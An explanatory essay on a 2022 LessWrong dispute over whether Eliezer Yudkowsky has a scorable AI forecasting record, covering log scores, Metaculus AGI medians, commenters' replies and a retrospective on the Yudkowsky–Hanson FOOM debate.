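# Jotto999's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's claimed AI forecasting record

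## What Yudkowsky said and what Jotto999 objected to

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that machines more capable than people could end human life. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on that danger, and started LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about it. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, credits him with many of the initial arguments about AI risk and thinks he has probably given the topic more thought than anyone else. Many people give his estimates extra weight for those two reasons, and a history of correct predictions about AI would be a third.

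On 20 May 2022 the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a short essay on LessWrong. Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky had several times implied that he had a great forecasting record without making forecasts that anyone could score. The first version of the essay said "claimed" instead of "implied". Jotto999 had practised forecasting on Metaculus, a public website where people enter probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. By that May Jotto999 had forecasts on 1,114 questions there, most of them entered once, with little effort, and never revised. Jotto999 described the results as slightly better than the site's crowd on some kinds of question and nothing special overall.

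### How a forecast gets a score

Suppose a Metaculus question asks whether a computer program will win this year's national crossword championship, and the small print states which contest counts. Ann enters 80% and Ben enters 50%. After the contest, the site's staff resolve the question, which means they settle the answer according to the small print. Each forecaster's log score is the logarithm (here base 2) of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the program wins, Ann gets log₂ 0.8, or −0.32, and Ben gets log₂ 0.5, or −1, so Ann leads by 0.68 bits. If the program loses, Ann gets log₂ 0.2, or −2.32, and trails Ben by 1.32 bits.

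One question is therefore weak evidence about either of them. Even if 80% was the correct probability, Ann loses to Ben one time in five. Over many such questions, she would gain an average of about 0.28 bits per question on Ben, and her lead would become hard to attribute to luck. A long list of questions also makes it possible to check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the events to which she gave 80% should happen.

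Questions about dates work similarly, except that forecasters spread probability over a range of years. Metaculus combines their forecasts and displays the community median, the date the crowd considers equally likely to be too early or too late.

### The statements, November 2021 to May 2022

In November 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about how abruptly AI would change the world. Christiano expected fast but smooth growth, while Yudkowsky expected something closer to business as usual until a sudden end. Christiano offered to bet on nearly anything and listed subjects where he thought he would do better, such as breaks in measurable trends and where AI profits would come from.

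Yudkowsky answered that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", a 2008 exchange with Hanson, an economist, on whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He also claimed that his early view of the importance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) had held up better than the views of other early effective altruists. He credited two other people with bold, correct predictions. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had foreseen that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could use it to master Go. Dario Amodei had foreseen that making networks bigger would produce the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, when others expected progress to peter out. Yudkowsky added that Christiano had no need to bet, because he could start on "a track record like this" by publishing bold predictions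 for the next five years.

This is the only passage Jotto999 quotes in which Yudkowsky uses the words "track record". Jotto999 first responded in a short comment, denying that any of this was a meaningful forecasting record and complaining of "massive degrees of freedom" (too many ways to decide afterwards what had counted as a success). The comment ended, "Log score or it didn't happen." The May 2022 essay grew out of that comment.

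The passage about dates comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Yudkowsky published in December 2021, a month after the exchange with Christiano. Much of it is an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that had asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a network on the scale of a human brain, then projected when that much would be affordable. Her 2020 report, as Scott Alexander summarises it in *Biological Anchors*, gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky attacked this method, arguing that AGI arrives when the computing power available meets the computing power required. He said that anyone can graph the available computing power, but the amount required falls as researchers learn more, and nobody knows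 how to graph that, so nobody can say when the two will meet.

He nonetheless thought Open Philanthropy's dates were too late. He was openly evasive about his own date, and called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that probabilities put into words would be stupider than his intuitions, and worried that voicing his feelings might harm other people's mental health. But he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

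The last two statements concern the same Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised?* "Weakly general" means that one unified system can pass a list of tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person. Among other things, the system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people. It must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT after seeing fewer than ten such exams, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play.

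The community median on this question fell quickly in the spring of 2022. On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that it had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* that it had reached 2033 by 18 April, and he connected the drop with three pieces of news. OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Google had shown PaLM, a large language model. A DeepMind paper on a model named Chinchilla suggested that laboratories had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power.

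In a public Facebook post that same day, Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending a lifetime watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions that you jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". The reward, he said, is that one's own remaining life can be "a random epistemic walk". He wondered whether a prediction of the Metaculus forecast three years later might be saner than the forecast itself.

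The sneer draws on a real principle, that a forecaster who can foresee that next month's news will push the estimate down should lower it today. But the principle applies only to the average of the possible revisions. Someone at 80% may rationally expect a five in six chance of being at 84% next week and a one in six chance of being at 60%, since those average out to 80%. That person will usually move up, and an onlooker can predict this even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The crowd's median hadn't moved steadily in one direction either. Alexander pointed out that it had also stood at 2033 in 2020, before it drifted up into the 2040s. Anyone who had predicted a smooth slide towards earlier dates would have looked wrong for quite a while.

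Alexander found the April drop strange, because forecasters had halved the remaining time in response to news that seemed to him no bigger than four or five other advances of the past decade. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had influenced them, since many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had announced at the start of April that he now expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Alexander did not claim to know whether this had moved the median. If it had, Yudkowsky had caused part of the crowd's movement towards his own view, and it would be odd to count that part as evidence of his foresight.

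On 12 May DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and hold a conversation. The median dropped again. Yudkowsky marvelled at the "strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string" to reach conclusions they could have worked out earlier, and added: "I didn't update off this." (The empty string is programmers' language for no input at all.)

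The size of the May drop is less certain than that of the April drop. Yudkowsky later put the April change at about five years and the May change at "that much again". In *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blogger who kept checking the question recorded a median of 30 January 2032 on 21 April and 9 January 2029 on 19 June, a drop of about three years. The log has no entries between those dates, so the median may have fallen further in May and then partly recovered. By 9 December it had reached October 2027.

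At least one forecaster revised his date in May for a reason that had little to do with being slow. David Johnston explained under Jotto999's essay that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If nobody found that combination exciting, the date could come long after the abilities themselves existed. Gato combined them, and Johnston moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. He was learning what laboratories chose to build as well as how capable AI had become, and a person with excellent intuitions about AI capability might have had none about laboratories' choices.

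### The pundit and the four requirements

Jotto999 opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets and that a recession may be coming, but adds that nobody can predict when. After every selloff, the pundit reminds the audience of the warning. Markets fall every so often, so the pundit regularly gets to do this. The audience can't tell whether the pundit forecasts better than anyone else, because no outcome would have counted as a miss.

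Jotto999 holds that to earn a forecaster's prestige, a person must register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree afterwards on whether the event happened, attach probabilities so that others can check calibration, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999 presents these as the familiar standards of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments showed how often political experts make statements too vague to test.

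Yudkowsky's statements fall short of this standard in different ways. His debate with Hanson has been on the record since 2008, but the two never agreed on what would settle it, and in 2021 Yudkowsky announced the result himself. Jotto999 calls this a post-hoc opinion, which is a fair description of the verdict but a little harsh on the debate.

"Well before 2050" comes closer to passing, because Yudkowsky wrote it in advance and it is almost a number. If it meant a median of 2040, and Cotra's figures imply about a one-in-four chance by that year, then AGI by 2040 would put Yudkowsky one bit ahead of her on that question, and no AGI by 2040 would put him about 0.6 bits behind. But even on a generous reading this is only one forecast, and reading the phrase as 2030 or 2045 would give a different result, so Yudkowsky could accept whichever reading turned out best for him.

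Jotto999 also objected to the ambiguity of "AGI". Jotto999 had heard several effective altruists say that this ambiguity would not be a problem because everyone would know AGI when it came, and replied, "No we won't". Even Metaculus' AGI question, which had written criteria, had gaps that could have prevented it from being resolved, until another forecaster, Matthew Barnett, proposed fixes. In the comments, Christiano agreed about the general danger and said he could easily imagine someone arguing that AGI already existed in 2022.

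Jotto999's most heated complaint is that Yudkowsky mocked the forecasts on Metaculus, which anyone could score, without publishing his own, "preventing a fair comparison". Jotto999 wants anyone who criticises scored forecasts in this way to publish a distribution too. As a general rule this seems too strong, because a critic can show that a forecast is incoherent without having a better one. But Yudkowsky also said that he had reached the forecasters' view six years before they did, and the public couldn't check this because only the Metaculus forecasts were published.

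### Five excuses

Jotto999 expected defenders to explain why Yudkowsky gives no numbers, and answers five explanations, two of them Yudkowsky's own.

One possible excuse is that forecasting takes time Yudkowsky may not have. Jotto999 replies that Yudkowsky chose to make a claim about relative accuracy, in the field he considers the most important of the era, and that he seems to follow the news already. "Just submit the distribution then," Jotto999 writes. In the comments, he explains that this only requires dragging the sliders on the question page to somewhere reasonable, pressing submit, and posting a screenshot if need be. This answers the excuse for any single question, but not quite for the fourth requirement, because a record large enough to exclude luck takes many questions and some patience. Still, Jotto999's own thousand or so low-effort entries suggest that building such a record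 can take little work.

Jotto999 responds most sharply to Yudkowsky's worry about mental health. He points out that Yudkowsky has told people for years that they are doomed, most recently in the April 2022 post, and doubts that he is sparing his readers an upsetting truth. If Yudkowsky has detected an imminent danger to everyone, Jotto999 argues, a transparent and level-headed assessment would serve them better. Alexander's reading of the April post supports this. He thought it contained almost nothing new about dates and that its emotional framing had hit people so hard, which suggests that withholding a median date had not kept readers calm.

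Yudkowsky's other reason was that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. They might well be at first, but Jotto999 cites Tetlock's finding that people improve with practice, and asks how Yudkowsky could know his intuitions are any good if he never tests them. Jotto999 doesn't object to an answer close to "I don't know" about timing, which one could defend by citing *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. But someone very unsure should still enter a very wide distribution, which is a forecast and can be scored. Jotto999 wrote in the comments that leaving it out "just obfuscates".

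Jotto999 says that experts generally have an underwhelming edge in forecasting, and perhaps a smaller one if they are famous, so nobody should expect to top a leaderboard of long-range questions on insight alone. This is the least supported of the five answers, because the essay offers no data on AI in particular, and how much deep knowledge helps could easily vary by subject.

The last excuse is that questions about the next three years can't show how well someone judges the next thirty. Jotto999 asks the reader to imagine two groups, one well calibrated on three-year AI questions and one not. At thirty years, both groups may do no better than chance, like Tetlock's dart-throwing chimpanzee. But anyone who does beat chance at that range is more likely to come from the calibrated group, and members of the other group can easily do worse than chance, because a confident wrong answer scores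 worse than an admission of ignorance. This is enough to show that short-range practice is worth having, but a good three-year record may still justify only slightly more trust in a thirty-year forecast, and the argument doesn't establish how much.

### Missing evidence and bad forecasting

Jotto999's argument supports well the claim that Yudkowsky has no track record in the narrow sense, meaning a large set of forecasts that were scorable when he made them and have since been scored. None of the quoted passages contains a scored forecast, and Jotto999 welcomes Yudkowsky's bets with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan but considers them far too few. The argument gives hardly any support to the separate claim that Yudkowsky forecasts badly, just as the imaginary pundit might be a brilliant judge of markets without the audience being able to tell.

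Jotto999 does sometimes lean towards the harsher claim. The essay says proper scoring would "probably make him seem much less prescient", but its only evidence is how experts generally perform. In the comments, Jotto999 went further on the separate question of human extinction, judging Yudkowsky's apparent odds too high by a factor of roughly a thousand, which is about the difference between 10% and 99%. That judgement relies on the lower probabilities of extinction given by people who scored well on other questions, and the extinction question has not resolved. Yet in the same thread Jotto999 also wrote of Yudkowsky, "I do think he would be good, if he did proper forecasting." The essay ends by asking him to open a public Metaculus profile, place forecasts there and start getting feedback before he mocks other people's forecasts.

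## Replies on what was claimed and what should count

The essay drew 112 comments on LessWrong, including one from Yudkowsky. Some readers denied that he had ever claimed a forecasting record, while he claimed a successful prediction. Others agreed that he had no scored forecasts but thought that people could show foresight in other ways, or that a prominent figure in AI safety would be unwise to publish them.

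### Whether Yudkowsky claimed a record

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who also expected AGI early, objected to the essay's first accusation, which originally said that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting track record. Kokotajlo had expected to be annoyed by a tweet saying so, but found the actual quotations much more reasonable. Jotto999 asked whether he would at least accept that Yudkowsky claims to be better than most Metaculus predictors. Kokotajlo did, but thought a person could believe that about their own judgement without claiming a record that proves it. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than those of most Metaculus predictors, though he said he had hardly any track record. He also thought outsiders who didn't know the AI literature could reasonably defer to Metaculus over either him or Yudkowsky.

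Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied", but maintained that Yudkowsky had heavily implied a track record, especially in what he said to Christiano. The change does little to weaken the essay's argument about that exchange, since Yudkowsky had used the words "a track record like this" just after listing his own successes. It matters more for the two posts about Metaculus, where Yudkowsky said he had reached a conclusion early but did not mention a record.

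Jotto999 made two more edits. Garrett Baker noticed that the essay quoted Yudkowsky telling Christiano he needn't bet, but left out that the two had since agreed on a bet. Baker said this made him trust the selection of evidence less, and Jotto999 agreed that the omission was wrong and added the bet. The other edit added a link to Christiano's mixed verdict on the FOOM debate, for readers who thought Yudkowsky had plainly won it. Jotto999 left in a misreading that a commenter named MondSemmel pointed out. Yudkowsky used "excruciatingly predictable" to describe the directions in which people update, but the essay presents it as his description of the forecasters themselves. Jotto999 replied that one can insult a group without naming anybody, which is true but doesn't correct the misreading.

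Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, suggested that the "6 years" in Yudkowsky's April post counted from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. If Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning works, and the Metaculus forecasters concluded this only after seeing the systems of spring 2022, he was six years ahead. Davis offered no statement from 2016 to confirm this reading. Jotto999 granted that it made the remark sound impressive, but thought it a shame that Yudkowsky had avoided the format that would have made the claim checkable. Davis also voted for the essay, because he found the sneering infuriating in someone without a specific record.

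Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, read Yudkowsky as saying only that Metaculus was wrong about one very hard question, as a physicist might about a question that depended on physics, without claiming to beat the site in general. Bensinger objected to the suspicion of Yudkowsky, and in particular to tweets in which Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky was "conning people" whenever he claimed to have known that some development would come sooner than others thought. Bensinger thought it was fair to ask for a recorded forecast, but far too extreme to call someone a con artist for lacking one. He wasn't asking anyone to give Yudkowsky credit or adopt his dates.

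Jotto999 answered that by "conning" he had meant the kind of thing a pundit does, rather than lying. He said his argument didn't require Yudkowsky to be good at arbitrary questions. He added that if Yudkowsky thought Metaculus was wrong on one question, he could publish a better answer to it, and that even a confidence interval posted on some other site would be "a huge upgrade". This was a modest request, though "conning" was still the wrong word for a claim that might well be sincere.

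Christiano's comment is the best evidence against Bensinger's reading. He said that Yudkowsky had made much broader claims. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky had written that a certain essay persuaded the sort of person who had fallen for Hanson's arguments in 2008 and was then caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes). Yudkowsky had also subtitled his attack on Cotra's method "The Trick That Never Works". Christiano replied that a forecasting method can only fail relative to another method, so anyone who says that X doesn't work should add "as well as Y" and be willing to test the two. In Christiano's view, Yudkowsky repeatedly claims to predict better than other people and uses this to dismiss their arguments.

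Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mediocre at prediction and overconfident about it. As background, Christiano recalled that by 2013 he had expected programs to beat the best Go players within a few years, and that inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance to language models scaling as well as they did. He didn't expect these recollections to convince others, and they shouldn't, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's shouldn't. But he established that Yudkowsky's claims went beyond one Metaculus question. Bensinger's reading fits the posts of April and May 2022 but not the argument with Christiano.

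### Credit for predicting that the median would move

Yudkowsky's own comment was about the April post. He wrote that by asking what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, he had implicitly predicted that it would update again by then, and that it had done so within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one" and criticized Jotto999 for leaving it out. He also thought it looked bad that he had once again understated his position.

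Eli Tyre replied that this missed the essay's main point. If the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, or, more likely, everyone including Yudkowsky would have forgotten the post. Tyre objected that this forecast could succeed but could not fail, and he took no position on whether verbal forecasts should ever count.

A commenter named artifex assumed for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky had made the prediction, and asked how much credit it deserved. To show the problem, artifex made two predictions about Metaculus' question on "general" AI, which has harder tests than the weakly general one. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later at some point in the same period. Both can happen, and the probabilities imply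 at least a 65% chance that both will (0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65).

The median forecast moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and then to March 2038 by the time artifex reported back. Someone who had predicted only the earlier dates, or only the later ones, could have claimed a success while knowing only that the number jumps around a lot.

The log score limits the credit Yudkowsky can claim. If an ordinary forecaster would have given 80% to a five-year drop within three years, someone who gave it 100% gains log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, over that forecaster when the drop comes. That is less than half of what Ann gained on Ben from one crossword question. The drop of May 2022 came after less than a month, which was more surprising than a drop within three years. But Yudkowsky had written "3 more years", so he can't claim credit for the extra precision.

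Artifex agreed with Yudkowsky that Metaculus medians sometimes move in ways that an observer could predict even on average, and that a perfectly rational forecaster's estimates would not. The forecasts on one AI question implied a 4% chance that AGI already existed. But artifex attributed such errors to a lack of effort. Only 601 people had more than 1,000 points on the site, and one user had collected exactly 1,000 by predicting on six questions, which takes perhaps an hour. Unpaid volunteers leave many errors, and spotting a few of them doesn't show that someone would do better across many questions. Artifex suggested winning one of the site's prize tournaments as a way to show that.

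Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had compared his position with "what the reality turns out to be", although only other people's forecasts had changed. The question will resolve when some system passes the tests. Until then, a median that moves towards Yudkowsky shows that the crowd agrees with him more, and the crowd could be overreacting.

Other readers offered some evidence about Yudkowsky's record. Peter McCluskey knew of one attempt by Yudkowsky to time the stock market, a purchase on 23 March 2020, the day of that year's low. RHollerith remembered Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. Jotto999 replied that the trade added little and that the remark about Go "tells us essentially nothing", because nobody can score how much of a sign AlphaGo was. The trade is better evidence, since it had a date and a price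 and put money at risk. But it is only one trade, and acquaintances are more likely to hear about a trade that was well timed.

### Foresight without numbers

The commenter adamShimi defended Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates. He argued that Yudkowsky thinks the evidence justifies pessimism but is too thin for a precise forecast, so a forecaster who gives one is inventing information. Jotto999 answered, as in the essay, that thin evidence calls for a wide probability distribution.

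adamShimi replied that a website accepts only distributions that a person can work out and draw. Someone's actual beliefs may be too complicated for that and still support qualitative conclusions. To enter a curve would then be like solving an equation that has many solutions, picking one, and labelling it "the" solution. This is a fair objection to treating any single curve as Yudkowsky's exact belief, but it doesn't rule out numbers. Someone torn between many distributions could publish the range they cover, say 50% to 90% for AGI by 2040, and agree to be judged by whichever end did worse.

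adamShimi also disliked the comparison with the financial pundit. Market crashes happen regularly and plenty of people predict them, whereas hardly anyone took AI risk seriously when Yudkowsky began to warn about it. Jotto999 agreed that it was impressive to have alerted people so early, but denied that this amounted to an informative forecasting record. The difference between the two cases is real, because a prediction earns more when few others would have made it. So far, though, what has come true is that AI became important and that many people now worry about it. The catastrophe itself hasn't happened.

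MondSemmel saw a clash between Yudkowsky's ideal of being a good Bayesian, who holds an accurate picture of the world and acts on it, and Jotto999's ideal of making public, numerical forecasts. MondSemmel argued that a person can meet the first ideal without formal scoring, because the results of their decisions serve as the score. Someone whose decisions keep turning out well must, on this view, be forecasting well implicitly. Jotto999 asked how anyone could tell they were a good Bayesian without scores, and cited Elon Musk, who has built very successful companies but is notorious for missing his own deadlines. Another commenter, TAG, added that success can lead to more success by itself. Musk is a good counterexample because his decisions have turned out well while his stated dates, the kind of forecast in dispute, have been poor.

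MondSemmel also complained that Metaculus points can't be spent on anything and that, as far as MondSemmel knew, the site penalised people who didn't keep revising their forecasts and sometimes rewarded people just for making a forecast. A reader named Pablo answered that regular use would still have shown Yudkowsky how well calibrated he was and how his Brier score (the average squared gap between his probabilities and the outcomes) compared with the community's. Jotto999 didn't trust the leaderboards much either. To judge someone's insight, he would compare their log score with the community's on the same questions at the time they entered each forecast, which removes most of the advantage of having more free time.

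Predictions of human extinction are a harder case. Jotto999 had written that the subject probably isn't that special and that he wouldn't care much about estimates from people who weren't calibrated forecasters. MondSemmel strongly disagreed, and asked how anyone could show that they were good at such predictions, given that a correct prediction of doom leaves nobody to work out the score or pay the bet. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by some date a probability of 99% and another gives 10%. If people survive, the pessimist scores log₂ 0.01, or −6.64, and the optimist scores log₂ 0.9, or −0.15. Since nobody can compute the scores unless people survive, they will favour the optimist regardless of who had the better reasons. Asking for calibration on other subjects doesn't solve this problem. But the forecasts that Yudkowsky had mocked were about when an AI would pass a list of tests,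 and people will be able to check those unless extinction comes first.

Donald Hobson gave an example of foresight that is hard to score even though it doesn't concern human extinction. Suppose someone in 1970 had predicted that technical progress would be more in computers than in rockets, partly because engineers could make computers far smaller but not rockets. The prediction was clearly right, but it is hard to write a test for it, even in hindsight, because any exact criterion can fail to match what the person meant, just as complicated laws have loopholes.

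Jotto999 liked the example and answered with a basket of questions that approach the idea from several sides:

- the share of GDP from computing, against the share from rockets
- growth in the power of the largest computer, against growth in the longest distance a rocket has travelled
- growth in the number of people who own a computer, against growth in the number who have flown in a rocket
- the change in computing power per dollar, against the change in the cost of carrying a kilogram into space

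The question about distance illustrates Hobson's worry. Voyager 1, a space probe launched in 1977, has broken the distance record every day since 1998 by coasting. In a basket one bad question does limited damage, so the method mostly works. However, it fits less well with Jotto999's own requirement of many forecasts, because the answers depend on one another. Someone who was right about computers in 1970 would probably have won most of the basket, and the four wins would count for much less than four successes on unrelated subjects. Jotto999 admitted that the work is laborious and that people had struggled for years to write good questions about AI.

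Bensinger shared and endorsed five points from the blogger Elizabeth van Nostrand. Narrow, precise forecasting is only one form of prediction. It works for a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. It is also much harder to fake, and people who predict vaguely and then take credit for whatever happens haven't earned it. A person can have a valuable understanding of the world without being good at narrow predictions. An understanding can also be true without being precise enough to use, as when an investor correctly believes that a stock is overpriced but has no idea when the price will fall.

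Jotto999 could accept nearly all of this. Jotto999 makes the point about faking in the essay, and the overpriced stock resembles the pundit's recession. But Van Nostrand's list counts against a stronger view that Bensinger attributed to Jotto999, that people should base their beliefs about the future on Metaculus and its best scorers. Bensinger thought that view would make a lifetime of ordinary knowledge useless, because most reasoning is asking how well an idea fits what one already knows. The essay's argument requires only that people who boast of being more accurate than scored forecasters should offer something that can be scored.

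### Whether publishing would backfire

The commenter lc argued that a public figure in AI safety can only lose by publishing dates. In lc's view, correct dates would earn worthless credit because everyone would be dead. If the dates were too early, people who never risk a prediction would use them to call the forecaster a crank, the public would stop listening, and AGI would arrive five years later and kill everyone anyway. Christiano's remarks about betting lend some support to lc's argument. He thought it was easier to mock someone for losing a bet than to gloat about winning one, and suspected that he and Yudkowsky might both lose socially by having bet.

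The commenter swarriner replied that Yudkowsky already runs the risk lc describes, because his name is synonymous with predictions of AI doom and vague dates won't protect him if the doom doesn't arrive. Swarriner also argued that Yudkowsky has built his reputation on intellectual openness, so his readers should want to find out if his picture of AI has faults. Adam B added that a concrete date might move some people to start working on the problem. Jotto999 was suspicious of anyone who hides their forecasts for the good of the world while telling people the forecasts are good, and thought such people more likely want to avoid losing prestige.

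swarriner's reply seems right about reputation, though lc does identify a real cost. A missed date is easier to quote than a vague warning. But the cost is a reason to keep quiet about the comparison with Metaculus as well, and lc more or less agreed, declining to defend the posts about the site's updates. In another comment lc was harsher than most of the critics. Regular forecasts on Metaculus would put Yudkowsky's reputation at risk in a way that losing a thousand dollars would not, lc wrote, and his failure to make them "says a lot to me".

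### The 2022 Review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on which posts from an earlier year were good or important. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote an entry on Jotto999's essay for the review of 2022. He said he kept referring to its main point, that almost none of people's confidence in predictions rests on calibration data, even among the rationalists on LessWrong. He wrote that experts forecast poorly, and that readers should stop treating expertise or a good argument as a strong reason by itself to accept a claim that forecasters implicitly dispute.

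Manheim thought the essay focused far too much on Yudkowsky. He said that few people in the community have a significant forecasting record, and that the community still does much better than most. He was more concerned about the widespread habit of holding strong opinions based on "understanding" without deferring to forecasters or explaining why one disagrees with them. This is fair, and Kokotajlo's comment shows a better practice. He thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he acknowledged that he had little record to show for it and told outsiders they didn't have to take his word.

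The essay came 133rd of the 161 posts with a net positive score in the final vote, which LessWrong published in February 2024 as *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. LessWrong users had published 5,330 posts in 2022 and only 168 reached that vote, though a post needed just two preliminary votes and one review to qualify. Yudkowsky's posts took the first two places. Second place went to his April 2022 announcement that humanity was probably doomed, which Jotto999 had called "blatant fearmongering".

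## Evidence from predictions that were never scored

Since Yudkowsky has no scored forecasts, readers can judge his foresight only by how well his unscored claims have held up. Rob Bensinger counts these as a track record too, because he uses the term for everything a person has got right or wrong. The obvious place to start is the FOOM debate, which began in blog posts in 2008 and continued in person in 2011. It fills about 700 pages, nearly all written before deep learning had achieved much.

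### Who won the FOOM debate

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about CYC, a database of facts that its makers enter by hand in logical form for a program to reason with. Hanson thought CYC was promising and expected AIs to be able to use it before they could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought it was "bogus" apart from a little mathematics. Zack M. Davis pointed out in a comment on Jotto999's essay that large language models had falsified Hanson's expectation, and this is even clearer in 2026.

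In the same comment, Davis warned against reading much into such verdicts. He thought explaining afterwards why your worldview was "less surprised" by events isn't much harder than rationalizing the worldview in the first place.

A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, tries to limit this problem by judging only the collected debate, rather than remarks picked from a lifetime, and by comparing how surprised each man's followers would have been by what happened. By its assessment, Yudkowsky did better on CYC and slightly better on whether AI would come before emulations (scanned human brains running on computers), where the margin was small because both men were very unsure about dates. Hanson did better on sharing and computing power, and slightly better overall.

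Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge or improvements, so a project that got ahead would keep its gains to itself. Hanson expected designs to converge, which would make sharing easy. The review calls Hanson the clear winner, because nearly everyone now builds on one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Some readers thought the same facts favored Yudkowsky. They replied that two language models can pass on what they know only by training on each other's output, and that laboratories mostly discard old models and train new ones.

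Yudkowsky had written about AIs trading with each other. The review concedes that they don't, but credits Hanson because people do the trading for them. Both descriptions are accurate, so the winner depends on how one rewords the question fifteen years later. Jotto999's demand for unambiguous wording is meant to prevent such rewording.

Computing power raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, anyone who believed him would have been amazed by the years 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used for training doubled every six months and most progress depended on it. Yudkowsky concluded from the same history that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He was surprised by how simple a design could start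 to generalize, and by how fast it improved with more computing power. But he conceded that such systems might reach human level without the recursive self-improvement he had told Hanson would be needed.

The simple design favours Yudkowsky, but the size of the machines favours Hanson. The review's verdict on this point also looks less one-sided in 2026, now that better algorithms account for much of models' recent improvement.

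In a comment on Jotto999's essay, Paul Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had been more right than Hanson in their 2008 disagreements overall, though not on every important point. He thought Hanson had been especially wrong about timing. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI was some 300 years away, based on asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, said reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way in twenty years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind used in her research, and it got nine right.

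Christiano faulted Yudkowsky for expecting AI to move quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, a prediction Christiano thought in 2022 was "faring poorly across domains". His assessment now looks wrong for mathematics, where models have since gone from mediocre to excellent within a few years, though not within the days or weeks of a FOOM.

Jotto999 also disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky, but said he would call the debate ambiguous if he had to resolve it as a forecasting question. That seems right for the debate as a whole, but it is too strict for CYC, where hardly anyone would now defend the losing side despite the loose wording.

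### Nine people in a basement

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he tended to picture a small team with a deep new insight writing, in their basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Christiano listed this among Yudkowsky's important claims that now looked quite bad. He wrote in 2022 that AI projects now cost billions, and that nine people taking over the world looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008.

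Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. As he remembered it, OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and about 60 when it released GPT-3, and he guessed that the right nine people could have worked 80% as fast. He argued that small software teams often beat teams of a thousand. He also said an AI would not have to outgrow the world economy to be dangerous, since it might kill nearly everyone with a $5,000 bioweapon.

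Christiano replied that GPT-2 had taken far fewer than ten people to build but was also very far from taking over the world, and that the trend was towards bigger projects. On the bioweapon, he said Yudkowsky had specifically described an AI so good at research that it could soon build more than everyone else put together. Christiano is right about this. Habryka's claim about danger may well be true, but it is easier to defend than the claim Yudkowsky made to Hanson.

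Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributors' list, some of them in jobs such as legal work and product management. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence" and said he had moved away from his hypothesis over the previous year. He still expected many small groups to stay within twelve months of the leaders, and thought AI coding tools might soon let a well-organized team destroy the large companies.

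So far the coding tools haven't had that effect. In 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but those are large companies with enormous budgets. Christiano had said that programmers working faster with AI was closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, especially if the companies sold their tools instead of keeping them. The companies do sell their tools, but they hold back their strongest models, which slightly favors Yudkowsky's picture.

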